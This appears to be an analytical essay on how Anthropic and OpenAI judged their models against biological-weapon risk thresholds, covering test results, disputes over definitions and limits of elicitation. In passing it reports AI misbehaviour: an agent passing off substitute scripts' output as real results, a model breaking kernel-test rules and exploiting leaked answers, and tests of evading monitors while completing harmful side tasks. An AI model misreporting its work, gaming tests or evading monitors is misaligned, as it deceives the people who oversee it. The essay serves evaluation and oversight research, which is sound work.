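| Getting past DNA suppliers' screening | One complete success | None | None |

The most surprising figure is the 83% on the first virology exercise, which is above the score Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in. The exercises required a model to complete a complex, multi-step process with software tools, and the 83% was the best of five attempts. Anthropic wrote that the two results increased its level of concern, but did not explain why a rule-in score on one of them was not enough to rule the capability in. Presumably the 72% on the other exercise and the weak results elsewhere counted against doing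 so.

Results on the biological weapons questions suggested the opposite. Both new models scored slightly below Sonnet 3.7's 18 and far below the cutoff. But people graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable.

The virology questions with images no longer distinguished between models, since even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Anthropic called this test saturated. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, by the research group Epoch AI, treats it as an exception among tests that are largely saturated. Anthropic and Epoch AI seem to mean different things by "saturated". Epoch AI looks at how close models are to a perfect score, and beating the human experts still left room for improvement. That room didn't matter for Anthropic's purpose, because the test can't rule out expert knowledge once every model outscores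 the experts.

Finally, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, including versions that had not been trained to refuse requests. They were asked to judge, without using a scoring system, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps in acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also said that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

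This evidence supports "cannot rule out" quite well. Anthropic's rule required strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and given the expert judgments and virology scores, Anthropic could not argue that it lacked them. The evidence would not have supported a claim that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4, since nobody in the trial produced a plan without critical errors.

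### Three findings at once

In the same system card, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it did rule out that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3 and that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level up. The evidence for these three conclusions was not equally strong.

The conclusion on Sonnet 4 rested largely on comparisons with other models. In the planning trial, it helped people much less than Opus 4 did, and Deloitte's experts placed it clearly below Opus 4 and about level with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. The evidence was weaker in two places. The planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so the ratio of 1.70 may be too low, and both virology scores were in the undecided range. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the result.

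In the activation report, Anthropic went further than in the system card, writing that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern. That is hard to reconcile with the virology scores, neither of which was low enough to help rule out the capability. The system card's claim that the model remained below the thresholds is easier to defend.

ASL-4 involved a different kind of attacker. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help to a state weapons programme that already has expert teams, for example with designing new weapons. Anthropic used three biological tests for this:

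- **Creative biology questions.** These covered unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic had no clear cutoff and called the result weak evidence.
- **Computational biology tasks.** On four of the six tasks, all the models were clearly below the level that would have caused concern. On the other two, many answers were above the lower cutoff, but Anthropic found that models could get high scores on some tasks by looking up published results.
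- **Expert questioning.** One specialist spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help experts develop new biological threats. The specialist found some help in at least one place, but no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic wrote that it could "confidently" rule out ASL-4. The conclusion is plausible because the threshold is very high and Opus 4 could not do the computational tasks consistently even with specialised tools. But the evidence consisted of one expert's judgment, a test that Anthropic called weak, and another test whose answers had leaked. Much of the argument was that Opus 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7 at this level and Sonnet 3.7 had been far from the threshold.

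Opus 4's result on the creative biology questions also depended on the scoring method. Its average score was 0.45, but it rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not know which attempt was correct. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had reported the best of five attempts for the long virology exercises.

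### Had Anthropic defined ASL-4?

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of ruling out ASL-4 without ever having publicly defined it. Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) relies mainly on a promise in the first version of the company's policy, from September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. The version in force in May 2025 still left the ASL-4 protections for "a future update".

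An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. The spokesperson said that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of protections, and that the company no longer had to define future levels in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee commenting in a personal capacity, called a version of the accusation false. He pointed to two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 (which covers automating AI research), and noted that the company had tested Opus 4 against both.

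Much of the dispute comes from using "ASL-4" to mean several things. Anthropic had defined a level of weapons capability that would require ASL-4 protections, and it could judge whether Opus 4 had reached that level without knowing what those protections would be. The accusation is therefore wrong if it means that Anthropic had nothing to test the model against.

Hubinger's second example is less favorable to Anthropic. The system card labels the research threshold "ASL-4 autonomy", but the company's policy required only ASL-3 security for a model that reached it, and an argument that the risk of misaligned goals was acceptable. An outsider could easily misunderstand what Anthropic had ruled out.

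After the correction, Lovely maintained a narrower objection. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define both thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model, but its 2025 policy contained no such evaluations for ASL-4. In a marked-up copy of the policy, Anthropic had discussed dropping the promise, but its main list of changes did not mention this explicitly.

The threshold was also recent. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic was still "working on defining" the capabilities that would require ASL-4. It announced a new CBRN threshold on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, in a note quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

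The narrower objection seems right, and it affects how far outsiders can trust the finding. Anthropic had no fixed score for the creative biology questions or the expert interviews that would have counted against the model. If the company had published its ASL-4 tests and cutoffs in advance, as it originally promised, readers could have checked the word "confidently" against them.

### What Jared Kaplan told TIME

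Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the same finding in more alarming terms. In Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he spoke of someone trying to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu, and said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

The system card contains no statement like this. In it, Anthropic reported "mixed performance" on dangerous knowledge and critical errors in every plan. It also mentioned a probabilistic model for estimating how test results translate into real-world help, which may be what Kaplan meant, but it did not publish the model or its estimates. Readers of TIME would have learned that Anthropic had calculations suggesting danger, but they could not have seen how strongly the calculations suggested it.

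Later in the interview, Kaplan was much closer to the documents. He said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Both remarks are compatible with an undetermined finding, since something that can't be ruled out might be possible. But the earlier remark suggests positive evidence of a catastrophe, and Lovely quoted that one. The subtitle of Lovely's article then described Opus 4 as a model that Anthropic had "classified as risky", though Kaplan had said the company was not doing that.

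TIME's headline also got part of the history backwards by saying that the new model "triggers" stricter safeguards. Anthropic had already decided to use them on its next top model, whether or not the tests showed a need.

### What the protections covered

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block harmful ones as they appear. Anthropic aimed them at long, detailed guidance rather than every isolated fact that is easy to find elsewhere. It could exempt vetted organisations with legitimate needs from this blocking. It also ran slower checks on past conversations and paid outsiders to report "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably get past the safeguards.

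To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic required a second person to approve access and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and terrorist groups, but not state hackers who specifically targeted the company. It expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to be imperfect.

The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests itself. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks, and did not publish the nuclear agency's results. The public evidence for the CBRN finding is therefore almost entirely about biology.

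### What stayed open

Anthropic withheld some biological cutoffs and results as too sensitive to publish, but shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. It also withheld the details of its threat models, the specific routes to a weapon that it worried about most, because describing them might encourage attempts. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public can't check whether Anthropic identified the most important routes to harm, as its policy required.

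Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how well its tests predicted real danger. Experts disagreed about how much a lack of practical laboratory skill would hold a novice back. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) called the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons "not yet empirically established". The report covered both models that had crossed the threshold and models for which the company had not ruled this out, so the safeguards for Opus 4 would be the same in either case.

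At release, Anthropic was "still evaluating" whether the model needed ASL-3, and left open the possibility of returning to the default protections. It explained the delay by saying that dangerous capabilities are inherently hard to evaluate, and that determining a model's status takes longer as it approaches a threshold.

Anthropic seems never to have published a final answer. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), published more than three months after the release, still described the protections as precautionary and said the company could not confidently rule out the capability. By then the protections applied to the whole Opus 4 family.

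The evidence that might have settled the question was also thin. In 2024, Anthropic had run a pilot study in a real laboratory with eight participants, some of whom could use a version of Claude while the rest had only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped. But both groups did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, which suggested that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion from so few people and was co-sponsoring a larger study.

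As stronger models replaced Opus 4, Anthropic had less reason to finish the assessment. It would have needed new evidence that the ageing model was safe only if it wanted to remove the protections.

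## ChatGPT Agent and the biological designations that followed

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made its own precautionary designation. ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined two earlier OpenAI tools, one for long web research and one for operating a browser. Its model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High in biology. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

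A month before the decision, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to trigger the High classification and that the company was increasing its safety testing.

### The threshold and the reason for acting

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In its threat model, the novice acquires or makes a known biological threat and then deploys it. Helping an expert design a new threat falls under the Critical threshold. OpenAI also worried about models helping experts with known threats and built safeguards against this, but such help isn't part of the High threshold. A finding that the model is very useful to trained biologists therefore doesn't establish that it meets the High threshold.

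The label also covers chemistry, but nearly all the tests were biological. OpenAI uses biological results as indicators for the whole category because it believes biological threats could be more severe.

OpenAI's main stated reason for acting without definitive evidence was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and ChatGPT Agent was a little better. Each recent gain might look minor, but OpenAI believed that together they could move a model across the threshold.

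### The test results

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing laboratory protocols, 108 open-ended questions | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, not above 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting with images, 350 questions | Human average 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
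| Hard literature questions, 10 questions | o3: 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |
| Hard virology questions, 15 questions | o3 usually fails them | Also failed them |
| Sessions with seven biosecurity experts | Scale of 1 to 10 | Average success rate of about 7.7 |

For the protocol test, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent published laboratory procedures with serious errors planted in them, described the failed result, and asked how to fix the procedure. The agent did better than any earlier model but worse than the median scientist. This is fairly strong evidence that it lacked some of the practical knowledge a novice would need.

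The same test also weakens the claim that earlier models were on the cusp. The o3 system card reported a score of 43% for o3, just above the median scientist. By July, OpenAI had removed more cases of contamination, in which a model finds the answer online instead of working it out. This lowered o3's score, and no model now reached the median.

ChatGPT Agent's main new strength is searching, which complicates treating looked-up answers as contamination. Removing them gives a cleaner measure of how well the model reasons, but possibly a worse measure of how much the product would help a novice make a weapon, because the novice can use an answer whether the model reasoned it out or looked it up.

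The tacit-knowledge test covers things that people usually learn from colleagues or from trying a procedure themselves. The conclusion depends on the baseline. Every model OpenAI tested scored above the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat the consensus score, which is based on the experts' most common answer to each question. The individual baseline seems more relevant to a novice, who is unlikely to have even one expert adviser. However, the questions were multiple choice, while someone whose experiment fails has to come up with the possible explanations themselves.

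The virology questions could not distinguish ChatGPT Agent from older models. Even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average. ChatGPT Agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% on long questions about each of the five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon.

#### SecureBio's tests

Eight people at SecureBio, which also wrote the virology questions, tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent by hand. They found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks, and better on tasks that require finding and combining many sources.

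The clearest improvement was on ten questions from a very hard biology test. SecureBio chose questions that o3 typically gets wrong and that require a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appears in only one publication. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With only ten questions, luck could explain some of the gap. A model with o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in 20. Selecting questions that o3 was known to fail also favoured the newer model. The result supports the claim that ChatGPT Agent was better at literature research, but not that it was better at biology in general.

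Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours testing the model. They found that it could locate obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in one interaction. It also got partway through a computer-based exercise in obtaining a pathogen despite existing controls, avoiding an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On a task that required specialised protein-design software, however, it failed to install the program, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the program's real results, a substitution that a novice might not notice.

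SecureBio also tried ten questions from each of two other tests, on human pathogens and molecular biology. During this work, the product appeared to change. It began answering after a single short step, usually about 15 seconds, instead of searching, reasoning and running code over many steps. Its scores fell below o3's. Those scores came from a weaker configuration than the one SecureBio had set out to test, so they are poor evidence that ChatGPT Agent lacked the capability. OpenAI reported the problem but did not report repeating the tests. The episode also shows that outside testers have little control when a developer can alter the product during the assessment.

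#### Who would benefit?

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. The model performed about as well as a subject-matter expert on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting. It did worse at carrying out tasks itself, partly because of incomplete answers and technical faults.

The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers moving into biology from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. For them, the model might reduce days of research to minutes. Less experienced users, such as undergraduates with some biology, would still need practical skills and the judgment to recognise bad advice. The model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts thought the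 real danger would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

This is closer to OpenAI's secondary concern, that the model could help people with expertise, than to the High threshold. It allows that a persistent novice might also benefit, but on that point the seven experts were predicting how other people would do.

OpenAI ran a trial with novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, one on making the plant toxin abrin and the other on anthrax. They had search engines for the first quiz they took and ChatGPT Agent for the second. On abrin, people without the model averaged 44.7% and people with it averaged 50.5%. On anthrax, the averages were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

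The trial was large enough to detect only a large effect, which OpenAI set at 0.6 standard deviations. OpenAI tested whether the effect exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. These values are evidence against a large effect, not just a failure to find one, because testing the same data in the opposite direction would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. A small or moderate benefit remains possible.

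The trial can't establish whether the model has High capability, because participants used a version with safeguards and refusals could have hidden what the model was able to do. OpenAI rightly presented the trial as evidence about its safeguards, but that evidence is limited because OpenAI expected a real attacker to work with the model for weeks or months.

### What the cumulative argument can establish

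OpenAI identifies a real weakness in testing with its argument about small gains. Suppose the danger line is at 100 on some scale, four successive models are at 93, 96, 99 and 102, and tests can be off by five points either way. Each model is only three points better than the last, which is within the margin of error. A developer that waits for a new model to be clearly better than its predecessor will release all four with ordinary protections, although the fourth is above the danger line.

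But the argument doesn't establish which model crossed the threshold, or that any did. In the example, a developer that measured the second model at 96 could not rule out that it was already at 100. If OpenAI's previous models were on the cusp, and its tests were about this imprecise, it could not rule out that those models had crossed the threshold either. On SecureBio's virology questions, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties. OpenAI did not explain in the ChatGPT Agent card what kept o3 below the threshold.

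ChatGPT Agent performed about as well as o3 on hacking tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was below High in cybersecurity. The model also performed about as well as o3 on many biology tests, but OpenAI treated it as High in that field. The difference must come largely from where OpenAI thought o3 stood in each field. The most important claim in the argument is therefore that o3 was "on the cusp" of High in biology, and OpenAI gave no score or margin to support it.

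SecureBio had found that ChatGPT Agent was better at searching the literature and at linking tasks, and that this gave it some new capabilities useful to a malicious actor. OpenAI could have made a better argument by claiming that these abilities separated ChatGPT Agent from o3. That claim would have been easier to test than a general appeal to accumulated progress, and it would have explained why the precautions started with this product.

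The cumulative argument is still a sound reason for precautions. A company doesn't need to know which release crossed a threshold before it stops assuming that none has. But the argument applies equally well to every later model, as long as each is at least as capable as the last, so it offers no way to end the precautions.

### How outsiders read the decision

Before the designation, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe in biology because they couldn't help a novice enough, but for ChatGPT Agent it had to argue that its safeguards worked. These included training the model to refuse, checking all traffic for dangerous biology with a two-stage system, and banning people who sought such content.

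OpenAI published more about these measures than about the threshold. On a difficult test set, its second-stage monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. The company acknowledged that people might find others after release, but considered the risk small enough because such attacks would be hard to find and offenders would face bans.

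The weakest assumption is probably that nobody could get past the safeguards repeatedly for weeks. A determined attacker may get around bans by opening new accounts, although OpenAI had measures against this. OpenAI's framework also requires High security controls in addition to safeguards against misuse, but the card describes the protection of the model's weights only in general terms and does not say whether OpenAI had met the High standard. An outsider can therefore check that OpenAI applied the label, but not that it did everything the label requires.

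The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, took a favourable view. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its senior technical consultant Nikki Teran recommended that other developers follow OpenAI in being willing to classify a system as High without definitive evidence. Teran also praised the detailed system card and extensive outside testing.

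Teran's praise came with questions about how well the safeguards would resist attacks, how quickly OpenAI could catch someone trying to misuse the product, and how it would vet researchers for less restricted access. Teran was less critical of OpenAI's threat model, writing that the company had "discovered" that making a biological weapon would require weeks or months of interaction with an AI system. OpenAI reached that conclusion through modelling with experts, and noted that its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers.

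Press coverage again reported a precaution as a finding. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the High label meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. But the article also quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the risk "very real" while adding that OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the model could enable a novice to create severe harm. Barak still thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

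### The same label on stronger models

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the designation again and repeated the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word. This time the designation applied to a model, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5, rather than a launch.

By the following summer, OpenAI was also applying the label to smaller models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as High in biology and chemistry: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. A year earlier, OpenAI had described the small model o4-mini as "not a High capability model in biology".

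| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry designation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Launch treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Precautionarily" treated as High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

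The label was still provisional in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a new reason for it. The model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, although two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, but said that wet-lab uplift studies (trials in a real laboratory) might change this conclusion.

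The card is inconsistent on this point. OpenAI wrote at the start of the capability findings that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, the same verb it used for Astra's confirmed Critical ability in cybersecurity. The biology section is more cautious and gives the reasoning, so it is the better guide to what OpenAI had concluded.

OpenAI's argument had also changed since 2025. It had previously relied on accumulated small gains, but now it counted the tests on which the model exceeded a set score. The new method is easier to check, but it might not have led to the original decision. ChatGPT Agent was below the 2026 thresholds on both the protocol test (54%) and the tacit-knowledge test (80%). The virology test had changed too much to compare, and the fourth test was new.

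OpenAI also chose its thresholds inconsistently. It used the 80th percentile of individual experts on three tests, but the higher consensus score on tacit knowledge. If it had used the 80th percentile there too, the threshold would have been about 63%, which every model in the ChatGPT Agent comparison had already passed. In 2025, OpenAI had called the 54% cutoff on the protocol test the consensus score, but it now described it as the 80th percentile. The cutoff is unchanged, but readers can't tell whether it represents one very good scientist or the pooled answers of 19.

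OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capability, as the Astra card did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both new models High in biology and chemistry. "Rated" could mean either a precaution or a confirmed finding. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests that OpenAI had also added. In one, the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. In another, it runs part of a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests relate more to what a model could add to advanced research than to whether a novice could use it to make a known pathogen.

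### When a provisional label lasts

OpenAI's biological designation was precautionary for ChatGPT Agent and still precautionary in the Astra card more than 13 months later. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra's hacking ability in less than four weeks because experts could test the model by having it attack real software. Biology has no safe equivalent of that test, so the long wait alone doesn't mean that OpenAI neglected the question.

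The wait makes the label less informative. The label applied both to a product that was roughly level with o3 on most biology tasks and to a flagship model more than a year newer. Customers and regulators who know only that a model is "treated as High" can't tell whether the evidence that it has High capability is weak or nearly conclusive. The only higher level, Critical, has a much higher threshold.

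Wet-lab studies may not make the label easier to remove, because OpenAI will often have released a stronger model before the results arrive. If a study found that an older model meaningfully helped novices, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its stronger successors would too, and confirm their label. A finding of no meaningful help would not be enough to remove that label, because the successors might have crossed the threshold in the meantime. OpenAI did not specify what results would lead it to confirm or remove the label.

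Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI has little reason to hurry, since it has already built the safeguards. Part of the burden of keeping them falls on biologists with legitimate questions. In the ChatGPT Agent tests, about 35% of what the second-stage monitor flagged on its difficult test set was not dangerous, and OpenAI accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses. That burden is reasonable for a temporary measure, but after a year, researchers could fairly ask for a review date, or at least an estimate of how likely it is that the restrictions are necessary.

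When a model keeps the label, it is more urgent to know whether its safeguards still work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, not a distinct jump. Its most consequential finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

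## What the documents say about elicitation limits

A test score shows what the testers managed to get out of a model, which may be less than the model can do. OpenAI included a sentence about this in the ChatGPT Agent system card in July 2025 and repeated it almost word for word for GPT-6 Astra 14 months later. In the later version, OpenAI wrote that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that more prompting or training, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different supporting software might reveal abilities that neither its own testers nor its outside partners had seen.

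A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose a score of 80% on a developer's test would be a sign of a dangerous capability. If a model scores 85% after a few simple prompts, a more skilled tester would presumably get at least as much, so the result is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, however little effort went into the test. If the model scores 60%, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a bad prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too early. The 60% is evidence that the model hasn't crossed the threshold only if skilled testers tried hard to raise the score and failed.

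This reasoning assumes that the model got its score without leaked information. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in browser software into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it remembered. In a protein test that OpenAI was about to retire, some unfinished versions of the model used the name of a setting on the test computer to work out how many answers were correct. Leaks like these can raise a score above the model's actual ability, in which case the score is no longer a lower bound.

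OpenAI's sentence also matters more for some of its conclusions about Astra than for others. Better elicitation could not overturn the finding of Critical hacking ability, because experts had already watched the model build working attacks. But OpenAI's conclusions in the same card that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement depend on how hard the testers tried. The sentence contains no estimate of how much ability they might have missed, so readers have to judge that from the methods.

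### How testers try to raise a score

Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show why developers use helpful-only models. On three tasks related to weapons, versions of the model from late in training scored lower than earlier ones because they refused more often. The helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly on all three.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) notes that models with their safety training intact sometimes outscore helpful-only ones, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals damages other skills. Astra's results were mixed. The ordinary model did better at predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (0.40 against 0.35), and the helpful-only model did better on a test of virus–host interactions (0.45 against 0.42). All four scores were well below OpenAI's indicative thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. Testing both versions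 and keeping the higher score, as Anthropic does, avoids having to guess which is stronger.

Anthropic keeps the best score from any point in training, which works for automated tests because they are easy to repeat. Trials with people take days, so for Opus 4.6 Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only model from one earlier snapshot, a copy saved during training. It then used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

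The time people get with a model is part of elicitation too. In one of Anthropic's trials, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 0.50, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 0.52, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 0.61. Scores rose with the time allowed, although Opus 4.6 is the newest model. Anthropic acknowledged that the differing conditions might partly explain the gaps in scores. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

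Allowing repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt has a 41% chance of solving the problem at least once in five attempts and a 96% chance in 30. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, counting an exercise as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded.

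Anthropic objected to counting the best of 30 answers in biology because an attacker could not tell which was correct. That objection is weaker for hacking, where an attacker can run each attempt and see if it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much this kind of feedback helps. On very hard questions from many academic fields, letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The difference was much smaller on research-level mathematics, where scores rose by 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 points without it.

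### The scaffold that more than doubled a score

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and organises its work. In one of its tests for automated AI research, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small program that does calculations on AI chips. The best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one.

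Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. The model's best result was equivalent to slightly less than eight hours of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than 40 hours with the experimental one. Anthropic concluded that existing tools might be holding the model back more than any basic limit on its ability.

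This is only one task, and both figures are the best of several runs. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 repeatedly broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test, though Anthropic did not connect this with the 427-fold result. The same card reports much smaller effects from other changes. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On a software repair test, telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools more and work more thoroughly raised its score from 80.8% to 81.4%.

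A new scaffold may change a model's score a lot or only a little. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks requiring a model to act independently. On such tasks, an old model with good tools may outperform a new one with poor tools. A developer that tests only its newest model with its usual scaffold could miss a capability that its customers already have.

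Anthropic was unusually frank about another test of Opus 4.6, which measured whether the model could time harmful actions to escape detection. It judged the model "clearly under-elicited", enough to undermine its confidence in the results, and it had no replacement test ready. This disclosure is more useful than a general warning that scores are lower bounds, because readers know which score to disregard.

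In a related test, Anthropic measured how often the model could complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitoring system. The model succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46% of the time when it had a private space for planning. Anthropic treated the higher rate as an approximate upper bound on what the best elicitation could achieve. Few of the dangerous capability tests include a comparable estimate, partly because there is rarely such an obvious advantage to give the model.

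### Computing budgets

Testers also limit how much a model can read and write before they stop it. They usually measure this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with budgets well above the usual ones and let them submit answers repeatedly. On five of their tests, the average gains from the larger budget were:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
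|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

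The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The study included no tests of weapons biology, so it can't show how much a larger budget would add there. On its 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when testers stop, a low result shows only what the model can do within that token budget, and an attacker who paid for more tokens could get better results.

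McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. A developer that uses the same small budget year after year could therefore miss part of the improvement the test is meant to detect. A review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes a complaint about budgets.

More computation doesn't always improve results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, but a much larger budget would have brought negligible gains because the model used its tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending generally raised success on Cybench, though unevenly. On a test of defensive security work, extra spending often went to more searches after the model had already missed the crucial clue.

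A score that stays flat over a wide range of budgets is better evidence of inability than a single low score. But it mainly rules out the possibility that the model just needed a larger budget. The model might still do better with a different scaffold, or if testers split the budget among several shorter attempts.

### When the model refuses to answer

Astra's four tests for High biological capability show how much a score can depend on the treatment of refusals. Because of its safety training, the model declined some questions or gave only partial, safe answers. OpenAI published a raw score that counts these responses as failures and an adjusted score that counts them as successes. Testers can also exclude refused questions from the score. The fifth column below shows the result, calculated from OpenAI's two figures on the assumption that a refusal originally scored zero.

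| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
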